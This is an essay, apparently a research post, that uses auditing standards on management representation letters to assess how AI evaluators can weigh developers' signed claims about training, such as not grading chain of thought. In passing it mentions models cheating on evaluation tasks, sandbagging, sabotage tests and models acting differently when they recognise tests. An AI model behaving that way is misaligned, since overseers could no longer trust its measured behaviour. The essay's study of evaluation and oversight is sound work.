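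The international ranking may change somewhat. The IAASB (2026) released draft revisions to ISA 500 and two related standards on 5 August. IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would strengthen the requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability, and responses are due by 15 December 2026. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) lists the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final standards, so auditors will use the current version for some time.

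### Facts the assessor could check

How much a representation adds depends on what other evidence the assessor could get. The guidance to ISA 580 gives special attention to claims of completeness and claims about intentions and judgments, for which other evidence tends to be limited. An assessor with enough access could check most other claims directly.

For example, an auditor can ask the bank for a company's balance. Once the bank has replied, the finance director's signed statement adds almost nothing to the evidence for the figure. The statement is still of some use beforehand, because it gives the auditor a definite claim to test. If the bank's figure differs, the auditor learns something about the finance director as well as the balance.

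An AI example is whether the scoring code in a particular set of training tasks could read the model's chain of thought. Anyone with access to the training records can check what the code received. Redwood thinks inspecting 100 random samples would likely have caught the error that exposed the chain of thought in about 8% of Anthropic's training episodes, provided the inspector knew what to look for. It estimates that noticing the problem would have taken a few person-hours.

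An outside evaluator that can only send prompts to the model can't check this fact against the developer's records. The records exist, though, and the developer has chosen not to share them, so the evaluator should not treat the fact as uncheckable and accept a signed statement instead. An auditor who was refused important records would have to consider qualifying the audit opinion, however firmly management vouched for their contents. An evaluator could similarly report that it asked for the records and did not get them, which tells readers more than a note that the developer "confirmed" the point.

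### Completeness

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company has recorded all its debts to suppliers. Checking every recorded debt against an invoice would show that the recorded debts are real, but would not reveal any that are missing. The FRC's guidance calls this a matter of the "direction of testing". To look for omissions, the auditor has to start instead with payments made after the end of the year, unpaid invoices, suppliers' own statements, and delivery records that match no invoice.

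A search like this can find a missing debt but can't prove that none is missing, because the auditor can only request statements from suppliers it knows about. XRB's guidance therefore requires the auditor to ask management as well. Management's statement is the only evidence that addresses the whole claim, including the part that the searches didn't cover.

An older version of the PCAOB's rules, which applied to financial years beginning before 15 December 2014, provides a good example. It covered deals with related parties, meaning people or businesses with close ties to the company, such as a firm owned by one of its directors. The auditor first carried out the required checks on these deals. Even if the checks suggested that the company had disclosed them properly, the auditor still obtained a statement that management knew of no others. The statement covered deals the checks might have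 missed and did not reduce the checking required.

For AI, METR's list includes OpenAI's assertion about sharing its elicitation techniques. METR could try every technique it received and still not learn of one that OpenAI had kept back. An evaluator could look for traces of such a technique, much as an auditor looks through later payments. For instance, the developer might report benchmark scores that the evaluator can't reproduce, or its staff might mention an unfamiliar tool in an interview. If the evaluator finds no traces, it still needs the statement but has somewhat better grounds for believing it.

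Some claims that look like checkable facts are claims of completeness. "We did not train against the chain of thought" covers every episode of every training run, so checking one set of tasks supports it only a little. Anthropic's earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. Redwood accepts that this would have been harder to find by inspection, but thinks the error may still have affected the model's behaviour because it came near the end of training. OpenAI's automated scan, described in Redwood's review, covers more than a person reading samples would, but a scan can find only the kinds of exposure its designers thought of, and only in the runs they scan.

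### Intentions and judgments

Under some accounting rules, the value a company gives to a bond depends on whether it plans to keep the bond until repayment or sell it earlier. Board minutes may record the plan, but the directors might not have meant it. XRB's guidance says that the auditor may be unable to get sufficient evidence about such an investment without a written statement of management's intentions, but that the statement is not sufficient on its own.

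To support the statement, the auditor can consider four things:

- whether the company has carried out its stated intentions in the past
- its reasons for choosing this course of action
- its ability to follow it
- whether anything else the auditor has seen conflicts with it.

A company's claim that it will keep its bonds for ten years is less believable if it sold similar bonds early in each of the last three years, or if it has a large loan to repay next spring and no other source of cash, even if its directors are sincere. The FRC's guidance acknowledges that evidence of this sort may be limited. The PCAOB's older rules had a similar example, in which a company plans to close a line of business and the auditor can't otherwise corroborate the plan. The auditor obtained a written representation as evidence of the intent. The paragraph did not specify whether this was enough, but the international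 text is clearer about that.

Suppose an AI developer promises not to let its new model do security-critical work without human oversight for the next six months. An evaluator could ask whether the developer has kept similar promises, and whether it has a reason to keep this one when unsupervised work would be faster. It could ask what logs or technical barriers would stop an impatient team from ignoring the rule. It could also compare the promise with other evidence it has seen, such as an internal plan to automate the security team.

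The question about ability is probably the most neglected of these. OpenAI's policy against grading chains of thought was presumably sincere, but at first the company had no reliable way to notice when a training run broke it. A promise from a company in that position is better evidence of what its leaders want than of what will happen. Sometimes even the intention is unclear. Redwood suggests that Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid training on Claude Opus 4's chain of thought.

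Judgments need slightly different treatment. If a developer states that it has no particular reason to expect its model to sandbag, the signature is fairly good evidence that the signer believes this. But the evaluator needs to know whether the belief is justified, so it should ask for the reasons and assess them itself.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. They show how much a signature or a refusal should change an evaluator's mind under one set of assumptions, but they aren't estimates of how developers behave.

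An evaluator wants to rely on the claim that the developer did not train against the model's chain of thought. Before asking, it thinks the claim is 80% likely to be true. It assumes that if the claim is true, the developer will sign a statement saying so 98% of the time, and will otherwise refuse because its lawyers are cautious or it is short of time. If the claim is false, the evaluator assumes a 50% chance that the developer knows. A developer that doesn't know will also sign 98% of the time, while one that knows will sign 20% of the time.

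Now imagine 1,000 such developers. The claim is true for 800 of them, of which 784 sign and 16 refuse. It is false for the other 200. Of the 100 that don't know this, 98 sign and 2 refuse. Of the 100 that know, 20 sign and 80 refuse. This gives 902 signatures and 98 refusals in total, so:

- Probability that the claim is true after a signature = 784 / 902 ≈ 87%
- Probability that the claim is true after a refusal = 16 / 98 ≈ 16%

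The signature raises the evaluator's confidence by seven percentage points, and the refusal lowers it by 64, because nearly every developer signs. Developers are only about 1.7 times as likely to sign when the claim is true as when it is false. They are about 20 times as likely to refuse when it is false as when it is true. This fits XRB's guidance that a refusal can be a warning sign.

The result depends heavily on how many of the developers with a false claim are honestly mistaken. The table keeps everything else the same.

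| Share of developers with a false claim that don't know it is false | Claim true after a signature | Claim true after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 9% |
| 10% | 93% | 10% |
| 50% | 87% | 16% |
| 90% | 81% | 45% |
| All | 80% | 80% |

If every developer with a false claim is honestly mistaken, the letter is worthless as evidence, because those developers sign exactly as often as the truthful ones. For this claim, reality may be close to the bottom of the table, since the known cases of training on the chain of thought all appear to have been accidents. But developers disclosed those accidents themselves, and a developer that had knowingly trained on the chain of thought would be less likely to tell anyone. The known cases therefore probably understate the share of developers with false claims who know their claims are false.

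An evaluator can make signatures more informative by asking developers to search their training runs before signing, because some that would have been mistaken will find the problem. If the search cut the mistaken share from 90% to 10%, a signature would raise the probability to 93% instead of 81%. ICAEW similarly tells auditors that representations are useful as evidence only if they are "informed", and not "mere statements" by people who know little about the subject.

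How much a refusal to sign reveals depends on whether signing is customary. Company executives sign representation letters every year, so an auditor has good reason to be alarmed if they won't. AI developers have no such custom, and their lawyers may object to signing anything. Suppose that truthful and honestly mistaken developers refuse 20% of the time instead of 2%, and half of those with a false claim still know that it is false. The claim is then still 62% likely to be true after a refusal. After a signature it is 86% likely to be true, about the same as with the 2% refusal rate. An evaluator using a letter for the first time should therefore find out why a developer refused before treating the refusal as an admission that the claim is false.

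The same example shows why a signature can't replace an available check. A check might find the problem in nine out of ten cases where the claim is false, whether or not the developer knows it is false, and never raise a false alarm. A clean result from this check alone would raise the probability that the claim is true from 80% to 97.6%, and adding a signature would raise it only to 98.5%. The signature alone would raise it to 87%.

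### The objection that such a statement is pointless

A critic might argue that the letter can never affect the outcome. If the assessor can check a claim, it should do so, and the signature then adds very little. If it can't, the standards forbid it to rely on the signature. On this view, the letter is a formality, and it may do harm if it makes people feel that they have checked something when they haven't.

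The second half of this argument is too strong, because the standards only forbid an auditor to rely on the statement *alone*. For many claims about intentions and completeness, the auditor can get some other evidence but not enough. According to the FRC's guidance, consistent evidence from different sources ordinarily gives more assurance than the same items considered separately. The guidance includes a management representation among its examples of internal evidence that outside information can strengthen. A company's record of holding its bonds and its ability to keep holding them make a stated intention to do so credible, but they can't show what the company intends.

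The critic also overlooks refusals, which an evaluator can observe only by asking for a signature. In the main example, when the evaluator asks all 1,000 developers, 82 of the 200 whose claim is false refuse, compared with only 16 of the 800 whose claim is true. With little effort, the evaluator learns which developers to examine more closely. This benefit shrinks as honest mistakes become more common. If 90% of the developers with a false claim don't know that it is false, only about 20 of those 200 refuse.

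Written statements also help in ways the probabilities don't capture. The PCAOB's earlier standard notes that they confirm what management has already told the auditor, document that it still holds, and make misunderstandings less likely. An engineer who says on a call that "we don't train on the chain of thought" may mean that no scoring code was designed to read it, while the evaluator hears that none ever did. Reading a draft of the claim gives both of them a chance to notice the difference. A general public document is a poor substitute for a specific written statement. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580* (2009) warns that a signed copy of the accounts is not enough to confirm management's other representations, because it doesn't ordinarily identify and explain them one by one. A system card that covers a model's training in a few paragraphs has the same limitation.

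These replies work best for an assessor that has other evidence to combine with the statement. They are much weaker for an evaluator whose conclusion depends on a claim supported only by the developer's word. The evaluator still has reason to ask, since a refusal or a hesitant answer would be informative, but a signed statement does not establish that the claim is true. The evaluator should then present its conclusion as conditional on the claim, as METR did with OpenAI's assertions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

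## Drafting, signing and dating the letter

An evaluator whose conclusion depends on a developer's statement has to know exactly what was stated, who made the statement and as of what date. ISA 580 has rules for auditors on each of these points. Most of them guard against signed statements that commit the signer to less than they appear to.

### What the letter contains

Auditors must request two sets of statements in every audit. Under paragraph 10, management states that it has fulfilled its responsibility for preparing the accounts under the applicable rules. Under paragraph 11, it states that it has given the auditor all the relevant information and access agreed in the terms of engagement, and that it has recorded every transaction and reflected it in the accounts. National versions, such as Australia's *ASA 580 Written Representations* (AUASB, 2009), use nearly the same words. The rest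 of the audit depends on these statements, since a sample of recorded sales reveals little if the company kept other sales out of its books.

Paragraph 13 covers the statements that other ISAs require and those that the auditor chooses to add. The guidance suggests topics such as whether the company owns the assets it lists and whether it has pledged any of them to lenders. The auditor may also ask management to confirm that it has disclosed every weakness it knows of in the company's internal controls. A similar disclosure would be useful to an AI evaluator, because a developer's list of known gaps in its safeguards against training on the chain of thought would show the evaluator where to look.

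Under paragraph 12, the letter must describe management's responsibilities in the same way as the terms of engagement. This stops management from confirming narrower duties at the end than it agreed to at the start. Guidance on a related standard, reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, suggests that auditors tell management at the outset to expect a request for the letter. An AI evaluator with no written terms would have to agree some with the developer before it could apply paragraph 12.

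Terms in the letter may also need defining. The specimen letter in the PCAOB's older standard uses terms such as "fraud" and "related parties", which other standards describe. According to its notes, the auditor may give management those definitions or have them put in the letter. AI evaluators need definitions more, because no standard defines "elicitation technique" or "training against the chain of thought".

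The same notes show how to handle an exception. A company that plans to sell one of its divisions can't truthfully state that it has no plans affecting the value of its assets. It writes that it has none "except for its plans to dispose of segment A", and cites the board minutes that discuss the sale. The signers then don't have to choose between refusing and signing something false, and the auditor can read the minutes.

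The auditor writes the first draft, so the signers may treat the letter as a formality. KPMG tells federal bodies to correct only factual inaccuracies and to add detail only if it doesn't change the meaning of a statement. This prevents a company's lawyers from quietly weakening the text, but it leaves executives with a long standard document that they had little part in writing. The guidance to ISA 580 touches on this risk. It rejects a general statement of legal compliance as a substitute for the letter, because this would not satisfy the auditor that management had "consciously made" each necessary representation. Putting each claim in its own sentence makes it easier for signers to think about, though an executive in a hurry can still skim the list.

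### Who signs

Paragraph 9 requires the auditor to request written representations from people who have both appropriate responsibility for the accounts and knowledge of the matters concerned. A chief executive who can speak for the company may not know what happened on a particular project, and an engineer who does know can't speak for the company.

The guidance assumes that senior executives know enough about how the company prepares its accounts, and that they will ask specialists about the rest. Its examples are an actuary, engineers who understand the cost of cleaning up pollution, and the company's own lawyers. The PCAOB's older standard also accepts signers who are knowledgeable "directly or through others in the organization". KPMG requires the head of a federal body and its chief financial officer to sign, and neither can delegate their overall responsibility for the accounts. KPMG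 vets the signers early in the audit and questions them about the risk of fraud.

The FRC's 2009 UK edition goes further and says that the board, rather than management, should give any representation that is critical to obtaining sufficient appropriate evidence. ICAEW's *Obtaining written representations in an ISA (UK) audit* (2018) repeats this advice for a later edition. Before the board approves the accounts, auditors in the UK and Ireland also tell it which representations they intend to rely on. The FRC's stated reason for having the board sign is that these statements are important. It also helps that directors have to question management before they put their own names to its claims. But directors usually know less about the facts than executives do, so the rule may give the representations more authority but make them less well informed.

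The 1992 and 1993 audits of Barings Futures (Singapore) show the risk of relying on a signer's title. The company employed Nick Leeson, whose unauthorised trading brought down the Barings banking group in 1995. Simon Jones, the company's finance director, signed the representation letters for both audits. Alcock's *Barings v Coopers & Lybrand; Johnson v Gore Wood* reports that the auditors, Deloitte & Touche, later argued in court that Jones was finance director in name only, knew little or nothing about how the company worked, and made no specific enquiries before signing. They were defending a negligence claim, so they had an incentive to blame him. The judge found that some of the statements in the letters were inaccurate but not that Jones had been recklessly fraudulent, according to a law firm's summary in Mondaq's *Good news for auditors* (2002). If the auditors' description of Jones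 was right, they could have discovered his ignorance by asking him a few questions before accepting his signature.

An AI evaluator would face the same choice of signers. A developer's chief executive probably doesn't know whether particular scoring code could read the chain of thought, and the person who runs that part of training may not know how other teams use the model. The evaluator would want an executive to sign for the company, and to know which staff that executive had asked.

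### Sub-certification

Some companies formalise these internal enquiries through sub-certification, in which subordinates sign statements to their superiors before the superiors sign the letter to the auditor. For example, each factory manager might certify to the divisional head that the factory has recorded all its purchases. The divisional heads then certify to the chief financial officer, who files these certificates before signing the letter. Each person vouches for a part of the business that they can reasonably know about.

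ISA 580 doesn't require this, and its guidance states that the signers' enquiries would not usually need a formal process beyond what the company already has. ICAEW's *Management Representation Letters* (2002), a guidance note that followed the Barings judgment, suggests a limited version for when the signers are remote from an activity such as trading in complex financial instruments. The manager responsible gives the board a specialised statement, and the directors attach it to their own letter and refer to it there, so that they keep overall responsibility.

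Auditors can also get statements directly from people lower in the organization. The PCAOB's older standard gives the example of asking whoever keeps the minutes of board meetings to confirm that the minutes are complete. When KPMG audits a federal body, it asks the head of each component where it does audit work to sign a separate letter. Like sub-certificates, these statements come from someone closer to the facts, but they go to the auditor.

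A chain of certificates can give false comfort. If every manager signs "to the best of my knowledge", the executive at the top receives qualified statements, each only as reliable as the enquiries behind it. A manager who knows the executive needs a clean certificate by Friday may hesitate to report a problem. An issue that falls between two departments' responsibilities may not appear in any certificate.

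For AI developers, the main benefit of certificates might be revealing internal disagreements. Redwood attributes the exposure of Claude Opus 4's chain of thought to miscommunication inside Anthropic. If the training team and the safety team had each had to describe in writing what information the scoring process had access to, their answers might have conflicted, and someone could have investigated. Certificates would have helped much less with the technical errors in later models, which the engineers responsible apparently hadn't noticed.

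### The knowledge qualifier

The words "to the best of our knowledge and belief" limit a statement to what the signers know or believe, so it doesn't cover problems they are unaware of. If a salesman has made a side agreement and the signers neither know nor suspect it, "There are no side agreements" is false, but "To the best of our knowledge and belief, there are no side agreements" is still true.

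Auditors accept the qualifier anyway, because no executive can know everything about a large company. ISA 580's guidance says accepting it is reasonable if the signers have appropriate responsibility and knowledge. The UK text adds that the qualifier does not by itself oblige the auditor to disclaim an opinion, if the audit has produced no evidence that the representations are incorrect.

Management must acknowledge its responsibilities without any qualifier when auditors ask it to do so again. Auditors sometimes ask for this because, for instance, the people who signed the terms of engagement have left their roles. The executives decide whether to accept a duty, so they have no reason to hedge. They may still qualify the statement that they have fulfilled it.

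The specimen letter pairs the qualifier with a confirmation that the signers have made "such inquiries as we considered necessary". A signer who considered none necessary could sign that truthfully. ICAEW worries that directors may read the standard phrase as permission not to enquire. In the alternative it offers, directors state that they have questioned managers and employees who know the subject and, if the matter calls for it, looked at the documents themselves. These checks must be enough to satisfy the directors that they can properly make each statement. The Institute of Financial Accountants' *Letter of representation* (2020), a model letter for trusts, uses this wording. The signers still judge what is sufficient, but they can't truthfully sign if they asked nobody.

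ICAEW also advises auditors to ask the signers what steps they took. This is probably more useful than any change in wording, because the auditor can assess the answer. A signer who only asked the head of trading and one who had two people reconcile every account could both sign the same sentence in the letter.

A qualified statement that describes the search behind it, such as "We know of no training on the chain of thought, and we scanned every run for it in March," seems better than an unqualified one. If an evaluator insisted on unqualified statements, the developers most careful about what they sign would refuse, and the evaluator would lose their useful statements. Less careful developers would sign without taking the words literally.

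### The reporting threshold

Auditors ignore clearly trivial errors, and paragraph A14 of ISA 580 suggests that auditors may give management a threshold for the letter. Without one, the statement that the company has recorded all transactions would be false if someone forgot to record a taxi fare. Executives who knowingly sign a literally false statement learn not to take the wording seriously.

Small problems that each fall below a threshold can add up to a large one. If the threshold is $10,000 and a company leaves 600 purchases of $9,000 each out of its books, none exceeds the threshold, but together they come to $5.4 million. The PCAOB's older standard guards against this by letting management limit its statements only if they still cover matters that are material "either individually or collectively". Management and the auditor must first agree on what "material" means, and the definition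 may differ between statements.

Under that standard, management cannot apply a threshold to its acknowledgement of responsibility for the accounts, or to its statements about providing all the financial records, all board minutes and any critical letters from regulators. There is also no threshold for fraud by management or by staff with important roles in the company's controls. A finance director who has falsified $400 of expenses has barely affected the accounts, but the auditor is relying on that person's word for much else.

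For AI developers, a numerical threshold could easily exclude something important. Suppose a developer agreed to report any accidental exposure of the chain of thought that affected more than 0.1% of training samples. An error as small as Anthropic's earlier one would fall well below that threshold, although Redwood thinks even that error may have affected the model. The definition in the PCAOB's specimen letter would work better. It treats an error as material "regardless of size" if it would probably change the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the information. But the developer would have to guess what would change the evaluator's judgment, so an evaluator may prefer to ask for every known case and decide for itself which ones matter.

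### Date and period

Paragraph 14 requires the letter to be dated as near as practicable to the date of the auditor's report, and never after it. According to the FRC's guidance, the letter can't be dated later because it is necessary evidence, and the auditor can't give an opinion before receiving it. The guidance also explains that the dates must be close because the auditor is responsible for considering events up to the date of the report, such as a fire or the bankruptcy of a major customer. A letter from two months earlier wouldn't cover those events.

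US practice is stricter because the representations must be made as of the date of the auditor's report. KPMG lets executives sign early because they travel, but the letter still carries the report's date. Anyone who signs early must tell the audit team about any change before that date that would affect the auditor's ability to rely on the letter.

Auditors sometimes need a statement from management in the middle of an audit, perhaps about a single investment. Under ISA 580's guidance, they may have to request an updated version later. The PCAOB's older standard describes what an updating letter contains in certain situations, such as when a former auditor reissues an old report. In that letter, management states whether it has learned anything that would make it modify its previous representations, and whether anything has happened since the date of the latest accounts that those accounts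 would need to reflect.

An AI evaluator could ask a developer almost the same two questions in a short email the day before publication. OpenAI gave METR its most important answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before METR knew which checkpoint was final. With an update like this, METR would have learned whether those answers still held.

The letter must also cover every period in the auditor's report. Accounts usually show last year's figures next to this year's, so management has to reaffirm what it stated about last year, which it can do by saying what, if anything, has changed. The rule prevents the auditor from relying on an old statement after management has learned that it was wrong.

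New executives tend to object to signing for months before they arrived. A finance director who joined in October may argue that she can't vouch for January to September. Under ISA 580's guidance, her late arrival doesn't reduce her responsibility for the accounts as a whole, so the auditor must still ask her for statements covering the full period. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that signers know about the matters they confirm. She can question staff, read the records and use the knowledge qualifier, but her statement about January will be weaker evidence than her predecessor's would have been. The auditor might reasonably want a letter from the predecessor as well.

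Staff turnover could be a bigger problem for AI developers, because the relevant history isn't divided into financial years. If a developer builds a new model by further training an older one, the earlier training may still affect the new model's behavior. A statement that covers only the latest stage of training would leave out anything that went wrong earlier, perhaps under people who have since left. The letter would therefore have to list the training stages it covers.

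### Whether signing makes people more careful or honest

All these rules would be more useful if writing and signing made people behave better. Standard-setters suppose that written requests have this effect. Psychologists have tested a related idea, that the position of a signature affects honesty.

Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman published the best-known study in the journal PNAS in 2012. In two laboratory experiments, participants solved number puzzles and then filled in a mock tax form, reporting their earnings from the puzzles and their travel expenses. The researchers paid them according to these reports but secretly knew how many puzzles each had solved. Participants signed a declaration that the form was correct and complete "to the best of my knowledge and belief", the same qualifier auditors accept. Some signed at the top of the form, before reporting, and others at the bottom.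 Those who signed at the top cheated less. In a field experiment, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their mileage, and those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 miles (10.3%) more than those who signed at the bottom. The researchers took this as a sign of honesty, since drivers usually have reason to understate their mileage.

Governments tried to apply the finding, but new studies did not replicate it. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six new studies with 5,794 participants. All five researchers who wrote the 2012 paper joined the project. The last study repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting even a very small effect, and found none. In the table, the effect is the difference in reported results between people who signed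 first and people who signed last, in standard deviations. A negative number means that signing first reduced cheating.

| Study | Participants | Effect of signing first |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, first laboratory experiment | 101 | −1.05 |
| 2012, second laboratory experiment | 60 | −0.53 |
| 2012, insurance customers | 13,488 | −0.20 |
| 2020, first five studies | 4,559 | between −0.05 and 0.11 |
| 2020, repeat of the first 2012 experiment | 1,235 | −0.04 |

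Kristal and colleagues also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had odometer readings about 15,000 miles apart before the experiment began, and they posted the data. Data Colada, a blog that scrutinises behavioural research, then published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data. In the data, as many customers had driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, nobody had driven more than 50,000, and the new readings were not rounded the way people normally round large numbers when writing them down. Nobody could tell from the data alone who was responsible. PNAS retracted the 2012 paper, and Mazar (2023), in *Living #100*, dates the retraction notice to 13 September 2021.

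This research compared two positions for a signature, but auditors would care more about whether signing helps at all. The evidence on that is thin and mixed. One of the 2012 experiments and one of the 2020 studies found no difference between signing at the bottom and not signing, though Kristal and colleagues thought this too little to support a conclusion. *Collective Honesty* found that 2 of 20 people who signed at the top over-reported, compared with 9 of 23 who didn't sign, but the groups were tiny. In seven larger preregistered studies, *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found that written promises to be honest might reduce cheating slightly. Cheating was still common among people who signed in the 2020 repeat of the laboratory experiment, where 56% of those who signed at the end over-reported.

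The participants in these experiments reported on their own behaviour, with little money at stake and usually no penalty for lying. An executive signs for an organisation, mostly about things other people did, so the results may not carry over well. The experiments also concern lying about facts the person already knows, whereas ISA 580's guidance is about whether people think harder and check more before they answer. For AI evaluators, whether people think and check matters more, because the known errors in developers' training came from ignorance and confusion. An evaluator could gather some evidence on this with little effort by asking the same questions on a call and then in writing, and counting how often the answers change.

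## Checking the statements, and responding to contradiction or refusal

The auditor still has to look for evidence that a signed statement is true, whatever effect signing has on the signer. ISA 580 also sets out what the auditor should do when that evidence contradicts management's statement, or when management won't sign.

Suppose management states that customers owe the company $4 million for goods delivered before the end of the year. The auditor can inspect the invoices and signed delivery notes behind a sample of these debts. Adding up the list of debts again would catch an error in the total, but not an invented customer. The auditor can also watch warehouse staff match goods to orders before a lorry leaves. ISA 500 warns that observation covers only the time when the auditor is there, and that people may behave differently when watched. Evaluators have a similar problem with models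 that recognise tests, since these models may behave differently during them.

AI evaluators already do some checks of this kind. When METR recalculated its time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without seven tasks it considered faulty, the estimate rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting the model's cheating as success gave 3 hours 50 minutes. Neither figure would have changed METR's conclusion. These checks tested METR's own measurement, not OpenAI's statements, but METR did catch an error in a developer's figures when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic's summary of a staff survey about their use of the model had counted one missing answer as negative.

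### Asking someone outside the company

The auditor can also write to the customers and ask what they owe. An external confirmation is a written reply that a third party sends directly to the auditor, and ISA 505 governs how auditors obtain one. The Irish audit regulator's edition, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 505* (IAASA, 2018), requires the auditor to keep control of the exchange by deciding what to ask and whom, designing the request, and sending it. A finance director who offers to pass the auditor's letter to the bank and bring back the answer may be trying to help, but he could also alter the reply or write it himself. Auditors have accepted forged bank confirmations before, so they test some or all of the addresses before sending requests, and may telephone the bank to ask whether it sent an emailed reply.

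The wording of the request also matters. A customer asked "Do you owe $40,000?" may say yes without checking. If the auditor leaves the amount blank for the customer to fill in, someone has to look it up, but fewer customers will reply.

A negative confirmation asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. Silence is weak evidence of agreement, because the recipient may not have opened the letter or may be happy to leave a mistake uncorrected. IAASA's example is that bank depositors are more likely to reply if the letter understates their balance than if it overstates it. Auditors may use negative confirmations as their only detailed test of a claim if the risk is low and they have tested the relevant controls, the items are numerous, small and similar, they expect very few disagreements, and they know of no reason why recipients would ignore the letters. An evaluator that sends a developer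 its draft report and treats silence as agreement has similarly weak evidence.

If a customer reports a different amount, the auditor investigates. The explanation may be innocent, such as a payment that the customer sent on 30 December and the company received on 2 January. If a customer doesn't reply, the auditor can look for a later payment or for shipping documents. This evidence isn't enough if the information exists only outside the company, or if the auditor suspects collusion and can't trust the company's own records. In those cases, the missing reply may affect the audit opinion.

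Management sometimes asks the auditor not to contact a particular customer, often because of a legal dispute. According to ICAEW's *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, the auditor must then ask for the reasons and look for evidence that they are valid, consider whether the refusal suggests fraud, and seek other evidence about the customer's debt. If the refusal is unreasonable, or the other evidence isn't good enough, the auditor tells the board and considers the effect on the audit opinion.

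Few outsiders can confirm a developer's statements for an AI evaluator the way a bank confirms a balance for an auditor. A cloud company that rents chips to a developer knows how much computing power the developer used, but probably not what the training rewarded. A contractor that built some of the training tasks may know whether its scoring code could read the chain of thought. Both would probably want the developer's permission before answering, as banks and customers sometimes do. A developer that owns its data centres and writes its own training code may have no outsider who can confirm much, so evaluators would have to rely more on inspecting records.

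### When the evidence contradicts a statement

Suppose management has stated that there are no side agreements with customers. One customer's confirmation then mentions a letter allowing it to return any unsold goods for a full refund. If so, the company may have recorded sales that it hasn't really made. Paragraphs 16 to 20 of ISA 580, which the FRC edition reproduces, tell the auditor how to proceed:

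1. If the auditor has concerns about management's competence, integrity, ethical values or diligence, the auditor decides how far they undermine what management has said and the audit evidence in general (paragraph 16).
2. If a written statement conflicts with other evidence, the auditor carries out further procedures to try to resolve the conflict. If it remains, the auditor reconsiders the assessment of management and the reliability of everything else that depends on it (paragraph 17).
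3. If the auditor concludes that the statements are unreliable, the auditor takes appropriate action, which includes deciding what this does to the opinion (paragraph 18).
4. If management doesn't provide a statement, the auditor discusses this with management, re-evaluates its integrity, and considers the effect on the other evidence and the opinion (paragraph 19).
5. The auditor must disclaim an opinion if management withholds the compulsory statements about its responsibilities, or if doubts about its integrity make those statements unreliable (paragraph 20).

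In the example, the auditor would read the contract file, question the salesman and write to other customers about side agreements. If the salesman made the deal and told nobody, management's statement was honest but wrong, and the auditor would mainly worry that the company's controls may have missed similar deals.

It is much worse if the finance director approved the side letter and then signed a statement that none existed. The auditor has probably relied on the same person's word about lawsuits, loans and plans for the business. Internal documents become suspect too, since a dishonest finance director may be able to have them altered. Paragraph 17 therefore extends the reassessment beyond the false statement.

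In the worst case, the auditor concludes that an audit isn't possible and considers withdrawing, if the law allows it. The board may prevent a withdrawal by taking corrective measures, such as replacing the finance director, but those may not be enough for a clean opinion. An auditor who seriously doubts management but still accepts its statements must document that decision.

METR reassessed a developer's other evidence in a similar way, though over a much milder problem. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Part of the evidence came from SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable at this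 than the report suggested. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but thought it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report had problems nobody had caught.

The correction gave METR some reason to doubt Anthropic's care, but it was also a sign of candour. If an evaluator penalised developers heavily for volunteering corrections, they would probably volunteer fewer.

Anthropic also gave METR information about a gap in the evidence. It had used an automated scan to estimate whether its training environments, the tasks on which it trains models, rewarded power-seeking, but the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic told METR that its staff had done a basic review of the unscanned environments and that these didn't seem more worrying than the rest. With this and other private information, METR downgraded its objection from a "significant" to a "minor" issue.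 That seems reasonable for a small gap, but METR had only Anthropic's word for the review and its result.

### Why some refusals force a disclaimer

No other evidence can replace the compulsory statements, and a gap in them can affect any part of the accounts. If management won't confirm that it recorded every transaction, any missing ones could be sales, debts, wages or tax. The auditor can't identify one doubtful figure and vouch for the rest, so the possible effects are what the FRC edition calls "pervasive". The auditor would then have no sound basis for an opinion on the accounts as a whole.

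A refusal to confirm some other matter may have a narrower effect. If management won't say whether it intends to keep a bond until repayment, the doubt may affect only the bond's value. Under ISA 705, the standard on modified opinions, the auditor could then give a qualified opinion that the accounts are fair "except for" the possible effect on that figure. But if the bond made up most of the company's assets, the auditor might have to disclaim an opinion. A refusal intended to hide something would also cast doubt on management's other statements.

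If the auditor can't trust the compulsory statements because of doubts about management's integrity, the result is a disclaimer of opinion, just as if the statements were missing. Otherwise a dishonest executive could avoid a disclaimer by signing. In New Zealand, where directors usually give these statements, XRB applies the test to the directors' integrity. An auditor who doubts the directors' integrity can't turn to the board for help with dishonest management.

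The automatic rule mentions only integrity. If the signers are honest but careless, paragraph 18 requires the auditor to consider the effect on the opinion, which leaves more room for judgment. This distinction would matter for AI developers because the known cases of training on the chain of thought were apparently accidental. An evaluator would have little reason to treat such an error as proof of dishonesty, but might still be unable to rely on the developer's other statements about training.

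Management can change the wording of a statement without refusing to make it. In an example from the FRC edition, management says it has provided all the agreed information "except for information destroyed in a fire". The auditor can accept this as a reliable statement, so it doesn't trigger the automatic disclaimer. But the auditor still has to consider how much of the accounts depended on the lost records. Likewise, a developer that admitted to deleting some of its training logs would keep its credibility, but the evaluator would still lack the evidence those logs contained.

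### Checking a claim about training by sampling

Suppose a developer has signed a statement that no training run let the scoring process read the model's chain of thought. The evaluator gets a list of all the training runs, picks 100 at random and inspects the records of each. Suppose also that the list is long and that the evaluator recognises every breach in the records. The numbers are invented.

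If 2% of the runs broke the rule, each run picked has a 98% chance of being clean. The chance that all 100 are clean is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%, so the sample has about an 87% chance of including at least one breach. That chance is much lower when breaches are rarer.

| Share of runs that broke the rule | Chance that a sample of 100 catches at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
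|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 149 |
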